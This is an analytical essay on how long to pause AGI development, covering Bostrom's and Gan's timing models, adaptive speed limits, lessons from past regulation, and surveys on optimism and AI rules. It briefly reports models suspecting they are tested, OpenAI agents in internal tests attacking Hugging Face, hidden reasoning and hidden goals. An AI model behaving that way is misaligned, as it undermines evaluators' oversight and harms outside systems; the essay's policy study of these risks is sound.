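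In one version of Bostrom's model, the risk falls by 5% a year before AGI exists. Once researchers have AGI, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. At these rates, almost half of the risk is gone after the first 16 months, and less than a quarter of the rest goes in the next five years. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause is about nine months. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build it at once and then pause for about 16 months.

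He also lets researchers test the system during the pause. They should then choose a launch policy instead of a fixed launch date, launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it fails. In the same five-year scenario, when people do not know the initial risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results make people confident enough to launch. These gains depend on tests that measure how a system would behave outside them. Such behavior is harder to measure if the model suspects it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often did in AISI's experiments.

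The advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom assumed for illustration. His model also places all of AI's danger at launch, so an AGI kept in a laboratory poses no risk of its own. That is hard to accept after 2026, when OpenAI agents running in the company's own tests attacked Hugging Face. A pause before deployment might still be the most useful kind, but the testing itself could be deadly.

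### The objections and Bostrom's replies

One of the sharpest objections to the paper concerns a footnote that allows the risk figure to mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The 97% threshold would then apply equally to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the survivors. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous. Yet someone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first deal is worse, because it would probably leave nobody, while the survivors of the second could rebuild. So if the second deal is unacceptable, the first seems unacceptable too.

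Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk would be acceptable. His later models include some of what the first model omits. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that such killing would leave people with very unequal lives even if everyone had faced the same odds.

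The reply addresses the 97% figure but only part of the objection, which also applies to smaller risks. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and safety progress is 5% a year, the best time to launch comes while the risk is still 32%. Few people would approve of killing 32% of humanity to give everyone else very long lives. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is also only a limited defense for a company that launches a system it believes has a 32% chance of killing everyone, because the company itself would be imposing that risk.

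A second objection, which AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raised in a comment on Bostrom's paper, is that people care about more than how long and how well they live. They also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. A theory that counts only existing people can still count those wishes, but Bostrom's calculation leaves most of them out.

Bostrom answered that people's concerns for their relatives might roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. He would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and worth studying separately.

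Studying one part of ethics at a time is reasonable, but the reply about relatives does not cover extinction, which would kill the grandmother and the grandchildren together and leave nobody to remember either. Bostrom also argued that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live equally. That is probably true, but someone can give future people much less weight than living ones and still think extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves. The evidence about public opinion is mixed. Another commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

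Even modest concern for the future greatly lengthens the best delay in Bostrom's basic timing model. One reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,008 more years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. The best delay was at least four years in every case in the original table, including those where it had been zero. Bostrom's paper therefore gives a good reason to count deaths during a delay, but its case for a very short delay depends on caring almost entirely about one's own lifespan.

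### Whether growth shortens the danger

On the impersonal view, the case for delay depends on how dangerous AI is compared with everything else that could destroy humanity. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if AI is less dangerous. Binder's rule also requires that the delay make AI safer, because postponing a danger does not in itself reduce it.

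The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that speed could make humanity safer. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. People value safety more as they get richer, so faster growth could end this period sooner. If the danger is 0.2% a year and the period lasts a century, the total risk is about 18%. Growing twice as fast would halve the period and cut the risk to about 10%.

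This conclusion depends on most of the danger coming from time spent at a dangerous stage. If humanity instead has to invent ten risky technologies to reach safety, each with a 1% chance of causing extinction, the total risk is also about 10%, whether the inventions take ten years or a hundred. Moving faster would raise that risk if people had too little time between inventions to learn how to handle them. The argument also assumes that richer societies buy more safety. Spending on AI safety is still tiny compared with investment in AI, so wealth alone does not seem to be enough.

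### Whether people learn by waiting or by using AI

Binder and Bostrom treat the risk as known, but in practice people would learn how dangerous AI is as they went along. In a 2024 model, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that people learn about a new technology's dangers over time and that some of the harm is irreversible. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually. A country that puts AI in charge of its power grid may be unable to go back if something goes wrong, so it has good reason to start with less important systems and expand as evidence of safety accumulates.

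In a 2025 paper, Joshua Gans instead assumes that people learn about harms by using the technology. Slow adoption then also slows learning, a disadvantage that Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out. A hospital cannot find out how doctors misuse a diagnostic tool if no doctor has it. Like Thierer's argument for trial and error, this argument is limited where a mistake could cause extinction.

Both kinds of learning are plausible for AI. Some flaws appear only when millions of people use a system, while others may take years to emerge however many people use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in a model where a company decides how far to scale up a technology that cannot be scaled back down, and a regulator decides what to allow. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society does if the technology is good and lose less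 if it is bad.

They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows. The company may go slower but not faster. If it goes slower, it has probably learned something worrying, and society is likely to benefit from its caution because the company is more tempted than society to take risks.

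For example, a government might let companies double the computing power of their largest training run each year, and lower the limit if tests reveal a new danger. Such a rule would also be credible. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the rules that give the best protection, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator would never want to abandon later, at least when the number of possible technology levels is finite.

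The result supports a limit that changes with the evidence rather than a permanent ban or a fixed timetable. But it does not establish what the limit should be, because that depends on how likely and how bad the harm is. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out the risk that a rival abroad will ignore the limit.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A government may want to promise both that the danger from AI will stay low and that its country will not lose its lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when it can keep both promises. The answer depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

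Gan illustrates the problem with judgements from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, about the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control. In his example, the government caps the danger at about 1.6% a month for each of three leading companies and allows a delay of no more than 12 months.

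Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Gan estimates that each halving would take about 2.9 months even if companies used all their computing power for safety research, so the research would take about 17 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month delay. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as he assumes, the government cannot keep both promises under any rule.

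In one plan that can work, the company spends a year putting all its computing power into safety without improving its AI's abilities, then follows its original development schedule 12 months late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so the company can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for safety research. The plan keeps the danger under the cap as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers would get nothing for two and a half years and would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

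The 75% and 8% figures both depend on a starting estimate far above the 5% and 10% medians in the largest survey of AI researchers. More generally, slowing down does not help by itself in Gan's model. The danger of operating a system grows with time, while the danger of advancing to a stronger one does not depend on speed. A company that takes twice as long but does no extra safety research runs more total risk because it spends longer operating each dangerous system.

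Gan's plan has most of the waiting at the start, while Bostrom's has it at the end. They differ mainly over when safety research is most productive. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, but in Gan's main scenario a month of research is equally productive at every stage. In that scenario, early research does more good because a method that halves the danger of today's model also halves the danger of every later one. A later pause becomes more attractive if research grows more productive as AI advances, or if old methods work less well on stronger systems. However, Gan notes that a late pause cannot undo a breach of the cap that has already happened.

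### Pauses in practice

Nobody can choose a launch date as freely as in these models, and Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, or governments might exempt their armed forces, so that the most dangerous work continued in secret. A pause that came too early might achieve so little that people refused to support a later one.

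Progress may also continue during a pause that stops companies from training new models but not from making better chips. If the computing power available for training doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, companies would have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. They might then make a sudden advance that nobody had prepared for. Supporters of a pause reply that a well-designed one would also cover chips and algorithms. That would remove much of the problem but require the much tighter controls that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

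Who pauses matters as much as when. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company pausing until a competitor catches up, because such a pause ends by itself. But he estimated that the leading companies were only a few months ahead. A government could impose a longer pause, but with more risk that it would exempt the military or keep the rules after they were no longer needed. An international ban could stop rivals from continuing, but one strict enough to work everywhere could become permanent. He suggests a smaller agreement in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle.

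If China did not agree to a pause, the United States could pause only for a limited time. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A nine-month pause might therefore preserve the lead, but an 11-year pause would not. People who think AI needs a decade of safety research have to show that an international agreement is achievable, because they cannot rely on one country's restraint.

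The work researchers could do during a pause depends partly on which models they have. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too simple for researchers to learn much from them, and Bostrom expects researchers to learn more from the actual AGI than from any earlier system. Both may be right, but researchers can study the best existing models without anyone training stronger ones. The need for advanced models is therefore a reason to pause later or to give safety researchers better access now, but a poor reason never to pause.

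AISI found that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which may also make them harder to study. If this continues, the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects may be smaller than he assumes, and research on today's models may be more valuable than research on their successors. A company could test this by pausing for a few months and counting how many known faults its researchers fix, although the count would miss faults that nobody has found.

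## Whether past technologies were regulated too much or too little

A pause in AI development could last too long or end too soon, and both sides of the debate use history to argue about which mistake governments usually make. A government can restrict a technology that proves safe enough, so that people lose its benefits, or permit one that proves harmful. Critics of regulation say nuclear power and genetically modified crops were regulated too much, while supporters of precaution say asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were regulated too little.

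A technology can be safe enough without being harmless. If it kills 100 people a year but replaces a technology that kills 10,000, restricting it leads to more deaths.

### Nuclear power

Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power, whose main rival for decades was coal. Coal plants release fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. Kharecha and Hansen's *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* gives an average estimate of 1.84 million additional deaths from air pollution if fossil fuels had been used instead of nuclear power worldwide. Discover's *Nuclear Power Has Saved Millions of Lives, Report Says* (2013) gives the period as 1971 to 2009 and compares the figure with about 4,900 deaths caused by nuclear power. Some coal plants are far dirtier than average, and the upper estimate is over 7.5 million,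 according to World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*.

These figures are strong evidence that nuclear power saved lives, but they do not measure any harm done by regulation. Measuring that would require knowing how many more reactors companies would have built under looser rules, whether those reactors would have replaced coal, and how many more accidents would have happened. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner doubt that fear of accidents was the main reason American companies stopped building reactors. (This is Steffen Foss Hansen, not the climate scientist James Hansen.) Companies had already deferred 122 of 191 nuclear projects by late 1975, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than companies had expected. Critics can reply that safety rules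 also made reactors expensive, so how much of the blame belongs to regulation is still in dispute.

Japan provides a more direct test. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, it shut down its other reactors and imported more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. Prices rose most, by as much as 38%, in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions with large and small increases. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of the population. This excludes any deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuel.

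They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima. But the shutdown could prevent only future accidents, so the better comparison is with those. To prevent as many deaths as the extra 320 or so a year, the shutdown would have had to remove a roughly one-in-four annual chance of another accident as deadly as the evacuation. The risk was probably much lower, so the shutdown looks excessive if one counts only deaths. However, a worse accident was possible, and the contamination of another region would also have been a great loss.

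The case resembles a ban on an AI system that finds tumours better than doctors do. The system would make some fatal mistakes, but so would doctors working without it. The case is a weaker guide to superintelligence, because researchers can count the deaths from coal but not those that a superintelligence would prevent or cause.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to supply vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in approving it had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. The researchers Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover replied that the rice had not been ready, because breeders were still trying to produce plants that yielded as much as the varieties farmers already grew. If so, earlier approval would have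 saved few people, although strict rules on field trials may also have slowed the breeding. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, but a court halted its cultivation in 2024.

Estimates of deaths from delaying AI have the same weakness if patients are waiting for something else, such as clinical trials. The rice also shows that a rule about a method can delay a product with a harmless purpose. Anthropic's early restrictions on biology questions similarly held up cancer researchers.

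Opponents of genetically modified crops expect to be proved right instead. The Nature Institute quotes a 2013 report in which the European Environment Agency warned that weak safety standards could make these crops "a late lessons case in the making".

### Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs

The phrase "late lessons" comes from *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 case studies that the European Environment Agency published in 2001. The 2013 report was its sequel. Together they cover the three best-known cases of neglect, including that of CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), the ozone-destroying chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators.

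| Substance | Early warning | Main rules | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | Dust controls in 1931, full ban in 1998 | 33 years, 100 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1922–25 | Phase-out in the United States, then Europe, from the 1970s | 50–70 years |
| CFCs | 1974 | American ban in spray cans in 1977, worldwide treaty in 1987 | 3 years, 13 years |

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules covered only part of the manufacturing process, and by 1968 inspectors had brought just two prosecutions under them. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, put the likely death toll from asbestos in Europe at 250,000 to 400,000 over the following 35 years. They also cite a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands.

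Some people were also optimistic about asbestos. In 1967 the medical journal The Lancet argued that "asbestos can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". Asbestos did protect buildings from fire, but it should have been compared with other insulation, such as the mineral wool that some American oil refineries had been using since the 1940s. Similarly, the cures that narrow AI tools could provide are not a reason to build general AI.

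The response to asbestos was slow partly because the diseases it causes appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. Whenever researchers showed that workers had fallen ill, manufacturers could answer that factories had since become less dusty. Researchers needed another 20 years to find out whether the new conditions also made workers ill, and by then conditions had changed again. AI companies can similarly answer that they have already replaced a faulty model, but researchers can test the new model in weeks, and they can still test the old one if the company has kept it.

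Leaded petrol shows what can go wrong when a company controls the tests. General Motors (GM) wanted to add a lead compound to petrol to make engines run smoothly. When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger in 1922, GM's chemist Thomas Midgley replied that streets would probably have no detectable lead, though he admitted the company had no experimental data. GM then paid a government bureau to test the additive on animals. Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the bureau had to send its draft reports to the manufacturer for approval. The bureau found no danger to the public, but other scientists objected that it had tested too few animals for too short a time. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies would therefore need the right to publish findings that the companies dislike.

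Optimists expect small accidents to give warning of large ones, and early accidents with leaded petrol did. In 1924 the additive killed about a dozen workers who made it, and many others had hallucinations. New York banned leaded petrol, and in 1925 production stopped for more than nine months. But the manufacturers blamed the workers' carelessness, and sales resumed. The accidents had shown the quick effects of large doses, but not the damage that small doses did over years to the drivers and children who breathed them. An AI agent's break-in at a website may likewise reveal little about the danger from a system that behaves well until it is powerful.

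Governments acted much faster on CFCs, which Midgley also invented. A few chemical companies made most of them and could develop substitutes, so a worldwide agreement was easier to reach. The treaty is an encouraging precedent for limits on AI chips, since few companies make the most advanced ones. But those limits may be harder to agree on, because some governments think AI will decide who dominates the world, and none thought that about CFCs.

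### How many alarms were false

Hansen and Tickner looked for cases of the opposite mistake. They had published an earlier version with a third researcher, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. To count as genuine, a case had to meet two conditions: regulators had acted against a suspected danger, and later evidence showed with at least 67% confidence that the danger did not exist. The 88 cases fell into six groups:

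- 28 were real dangers, such as acid rain.
- 32 were still undecided, including genetically modified crops.
- 11 had never led to regulation, such as the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism.
- 7 looked like false alarms only because critics had ignored part of the danger. Hansen and Tickner put nuclear power here because of its waste and cost.
- 6 involved a trade-off between risks. For example, nitrites in bacon can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent deadly food poisoning.
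- 4 were genuine false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Four false alarms in 88 cases is less than 5%, but the undecided cases may yet turn out to be false alarms. Among the cases that the evidence clearly settled, 28 dangers were real and four were false alarms, or one in eight. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the reviewers called some highly uncertain risks real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values.

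The definition also leaves out most of what critics mean by excessive regulation, because it covers only whether a danger existed and not whether the rules did more harm than good. Reactors can melt down, so nuclear power could never have counted as a false alarm, no matter how many people died from coal smoke because reactors were not built. Similarly, AI agents do break into computers, but a rule meant to prevent this could still do more harm than good.

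Only two of the four false alarms led regulators to restrict a product. These were saccharin, a sweetener that causes cancer in rats but apparently not in people, and food irradiation, which kills bacteria. In the third, officials expected a plant disease to return and urged farmers to plant extra maize. The fourth was the American campaign against swine flu in 1976, which began after a soldier died. The government set out to vaccinate everyone and reached about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of a rare nerve disease that was more common among vaccinated people.

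One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Some officials privately rejected this because they thought distribution would take too long. Buterin's proposed emergency halt to AI computing resembles the adviser's plan, and would avoid the officials' objection if the chips could stop within a week.

### The selection problem

Neither body of evidence shows which mistake is more common. The European Environment Agency chose its 14 cases from well-known hazards, so it knew how each had ended. It acknowledges that most contributors had taken part in the events they described. The agency also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but found none suitable. Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases came largely from books by people trying to show that regulation is excessive.

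Suppose companies introduce 1,000 products, of which 100 are harmful. Regulators restrict 60 of the harmful products and 90 of the harmless ones. A book about the 40 harmful products they missed will make regulation look too lax, and a book about the 90 harmless products they restricted will make it look too strict. Neither will mention the 870 correct decisions. A fair count would have to start from a list of products or warnings drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. Even then, one missed product like asbestos could do more harm than all 90 needless restrictions combined.

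Governments seem more likely to regulate too much when harm is quick and easy to trace, and too little when it is slow or hidden. As optimists point out, drug regulators have reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a dangerous drug appear quickly and are easy to identify. A ban on asbestos, however, would have cost companies money immediately, while the deaths it would have prevented were decades away. The European Environment Agency says more generally that the costs of prevention are usually clear and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are unclear and delayed.

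AI can cause both immediate and delayed harm. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, newspapers may report it the next day, but a model that hides its goals may harm no one until it is too late to correct it. A government could therefore be too strict with chatbots and too lenient with systems that might escape human control.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that when a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. The physiologist Yandell Henderson had warned in 1925 that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed the harm. Refiners could have chosen an alcohol additive that worked as well then, but fifty years later they had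 to replace a fuel that millions of cars used.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out badly. The European Environment Agency wanted several ways of meeting each need, so that no single material would become as hard to replace as asbestos or CFCs. For AI, this might mean that a hospital keeps staff who can work without its diagnostic system. However, correction is impossible once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

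Restrictions can also be hard to undo. After American companies stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the 1970s, the industry lost suppliers and experienced workers and could not recover quickly when opinion changed. This weakens the argument that governments can simply end an AI pause that has gone on too long. AI companies would probably recover faster from a short pause, because they would still have their chips and models. But a ban that closed chip factories for 20 years could do lasting damage.

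AI changes much faster than any of these technologies did. Even the successful treaty on CFCs came 13 years after the warning, and an AI company may release several generations of models in that time. Companies can react quickly, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, but its two-week pause was voluntary. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which would be one way to avoid Collingridge's dilemma because a regulator could set it before the effects were clear.

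Humanity survived all these mistakes. Asbestos killed a great many people, but the survivors could study the deaths and ban the material. No history of technology could include a mistake that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it, so the lack of such a case is little evidence that one won't happen. Where an AI failure would be local, as with a system that reads medical scans, the history of nuclear power is a good reason to count the deaths that strict rules might cause. None of these cases closely matches a system that could escape human control. Damage to the ozone layer is the most similar because it was worldwide, but it built up slowly enough for governments to take 13 years to agree on a treaty.

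## Whether optimism lowers support for regulation

Critics of techno-optimism expect hopes for AI to hold back regulation, as happened with asbestos, which The Lancet praised three decades before Britain banned it. They assume that expecting AI to solve global problems makes people want fewer rules for it. Even if optimists do want fewer rules, their politics could explain both attitudes. Researchers can test whether optimism itself lowers support for regulation by giving a randomly chosen group of participants a reason for hope about AI, then asking all participants about regulation.

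### Experiments with hopeful messages

The most directly relevant experiment is about AI and the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and cleaner power. Two others read that AI could eventually use as much electricity as whole countries. In each pair, one text cited a scientist and the other cited the news, but the source made little difference. The fifth group, a control, read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

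| Opinion | Control group's average | Effect of hopeful texts | Effect of negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-controlled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The hopeful texts made people much more optimistic about AI's effect on the environment, but support for stricter rules fell by only 4.2 points, and even that fall may be due to chance. If the texts had no effect, about 7% of such experiments would still show a fall at least this large (a one-sided p-value of 0.069), and researchers usually want a figure below 5%. A one-sided test is reasonable here because Brodeur and his colleagues registered their prediction before they collected the data. A test that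 allows for a change in either direction gives about 14%. The true effect could plausibly lie between a fall of 10 points and a rise of 1. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists lower support for regulation among the effects of positive messages.

Support fell by 6 points among people whose hopeful text cited the news, which is statistically significant on a one-sided test, but by only 2.5 points among those whose text cited a scientist. The two texts were otherwise almost identical, so the difference is probably noise. The negative texts raised support by 5.4 points, which is significant on a one-sided test but narrowly misses significance on a two-sided one. The clearest result is the gap of nearly 10 points between readers of hopeful and negative texts, which is too large to be due to chance. What people read about AI affects how much they want to regulate it, but it is unclear how much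 of the gap comes from the hopeful texts.

Even if the fall of 4.2 points is real, it is small. Average support would drop from about 42 to about 37, so hopeful readers would still favour stricter rules. At the same rate, a person's optimism would have to rise from −100 to 100, the full length of the scale, for their support to fall by about 41 points.

The hopeful texts raised support for subsidies much more than they lowered support for rules. But they were about energy use in buildings, which gave people a direct reason to want subsidies for AI-controlled heating, and they did not make people noticeably more optimistic about AI's effect on humanity. Brodeur and colleagues also asked only about environmental rules, so the experiment did not test support for rules on catastrophic risk. Someone who learns that AI is better for the environment than she thought has a good reason to see less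 need for environmental rules, but she may still want the government to check whether a new model could help a terrorist make a virus.

A second American experiment, in May 2024, used texts about AI in general. About 830 people read a mock news article on how AI would improve health care, work, education and public safety. About 880 read a matching article on its dangers, and 1,330 read only a short definition of AI. The hopeful article raised people's expectations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale and increased their support for developing AI, but it did not make them think federal regulation was less important. The article on dangers raised the importance people gave to regulation by 0.21 points and made them more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it.

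So fear seems to raise support for rules more reliably than hope lowers it. One possible reason is that the hopeful article changed people's expectations only half as much as the article on dangers. Both experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a short text. Years of hearing that AI will cure cancer might have a larger effect, but neither these texts nor Hoes and Gilardi's headlines can reproduce that exposure.

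### What hopeful people want

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That share was 83% among people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country over the next ten years, 57% among those who expected good and bad effects in equal measure, and still 43% among those who expected a very positive effect. Another 53% of the most optimistic group thought the amount of regulation was about right, so hardly any of them thought the government had done too much. Surveys cannot easily show whether optimism causes these differences in opinion.

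Only 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people, were in the most hopeful group, so the estimate that 43% of them think the government has done too little could easily be wrong by ten points. Optimists still seem much less eager for new rules than pessimists. Party loyalty may explain part of this gap if Republicans are also more hopeful about AI, because 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans wanted more regulation. If hope explained the whole gap and everyone became as hopeful as the top 7%, the share of Americans who think the government has done too little would fall from 65% to 43%, but few would want weaker rules than they have now.

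Critics can reply that contentment is enough to cause under-regulation, because if the present rules are too weak, a voter who thinks they are about right will not press for stronger ones. That is fair, but such a voter is a passive supporter of weak rules, not an accelerationist. Accelerationists seem to be rare. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, found in March that 44% of 6,594 people were optimistic about AI's future, but only 2% of the whole sample thought it was advancing too slowly.

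For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On average, people in all seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation. Those who thought AI very risky agreed more strongly, as did those who knew more about it. Trust in technology companies made no clear difference, although one might expect people who trust the industry to see less need for rules.

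Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. They randomly varied the proposals' features, such as whether the aim was safety or innovation and whether governments or companies were in charge. People chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation. Because the aim varied at random, it must have caused this difference. People who were worried about AI had a stronger preference for safety, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers could not assign people their beliefs. The overall preference for safety was weaker in India and among well-paid, highly educated managers and professionals, who probably have more influence on the law than most people. In China, it was not statistically significant.

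Someone can expect both large benefits and large dangers from AI, as Amodei does, so worry about risk does not rule out optimism. O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, measured expected benefits directly. In spring 2021 they asked 3,524 American adults about six uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, policing and weapons. People who expected AI to benefit them or society were more willing to see it used, but these expectations did not drive their views on governing it. A separate survey of 425 students who had just taken a graduate course in AI found that they supported its use more than the public did, but were no more supportive of regulating it.

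The statistical model behind these results assumes that expected benefits influence support for AI, not the reverse. That may be wrong, since someone who already likes a product may persuade herself that it is useful. The mistake would matter more for the finding about use than for the one about governance, because reverse influence would normally create a link between expected benefits and support, and the researchers found no such link for governance. However, techno-scepticism, a general attitude that includes opposition to using technology to solve social problems, was an important influence on people's views of AI. A general faith in technology might therefore affect support for rules even if hope for a particular benefit does not.

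Other research also links hope to support for using AI. Jungherr (2026) reports in *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* that expected benefits are a central reason people support governments' use of AI. The nine-country survey behind *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) came closer to measuring the hope that critics have in mind, because it asked how much people agreed that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats. Americans' average agreement with this and three other statements about AI's benefits was 4.55 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above neutral. But the researchers wanted to explain support for military AI, so their results do not show whether people with this hope want fewer rules.

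*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier surveys in which AI experts broadly supported regulation and safety measures. In one study, experts and American voters both favoured regulation, although the voters thought dangers to society as a whole were more likely and would do more harm. People who expect less danger from AI can therefore still support regulation.

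Political loyalties also matter. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 Germans from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the proposed rules were adequate. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which answers help to predict which others. This method is good at finding connections, but some may be uninformative. For example, someone who says the planned rules are too lax will usually also say that AI needs legal requirements, but this connection does not show where either opinion came from.

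People can also oppose regulation for reasons unrelated to optimism. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Rivalry with China is another reason. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a consultancy's test of political arguments, some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so they objected to one country acting alone rather than to regulation itself.

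### Whether promised cures reassure people

Ruxandra Teslo (2026), a writer with a background in biology, argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that the prospect of curing cancer will not win over a hostile public, despite the hopes of many AI leaders, because people are mainly afraid of losing control over their lives. She starts from a poll in which Americans were more hostile to building data centres than nuclear power plants. She suspects that complaints about data centres' use of water and electricity often stand in for a vaguer fear that machines will make people unnecessary.

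The most concrete form of this fear is losing one's job. Teslo cites a 2026 Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which 64% worried about job losses from AI. Work gives people status, a sense of belonging and some control over their lives as well as an income. In polls, most Americans would rather the government respond to AI by creating good jobs than by paying people direct support. A cure for cancer would not restore the status or belonging an accountant lost with her job. Teslo considers curing disease a noble aim, but not one worth a permanent loss of purpose for most of humanity.

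She notes that people as far apart as Amodei and the investor David Sacks, whom she places among the accelerationists, have settled on the same promise. She thinks they agree because modern societies know how to talk about health and comfort but have become much less sure how to talk about dignity and purpose. She thinks the promise reflects "an impoverished conception of what human beings are".

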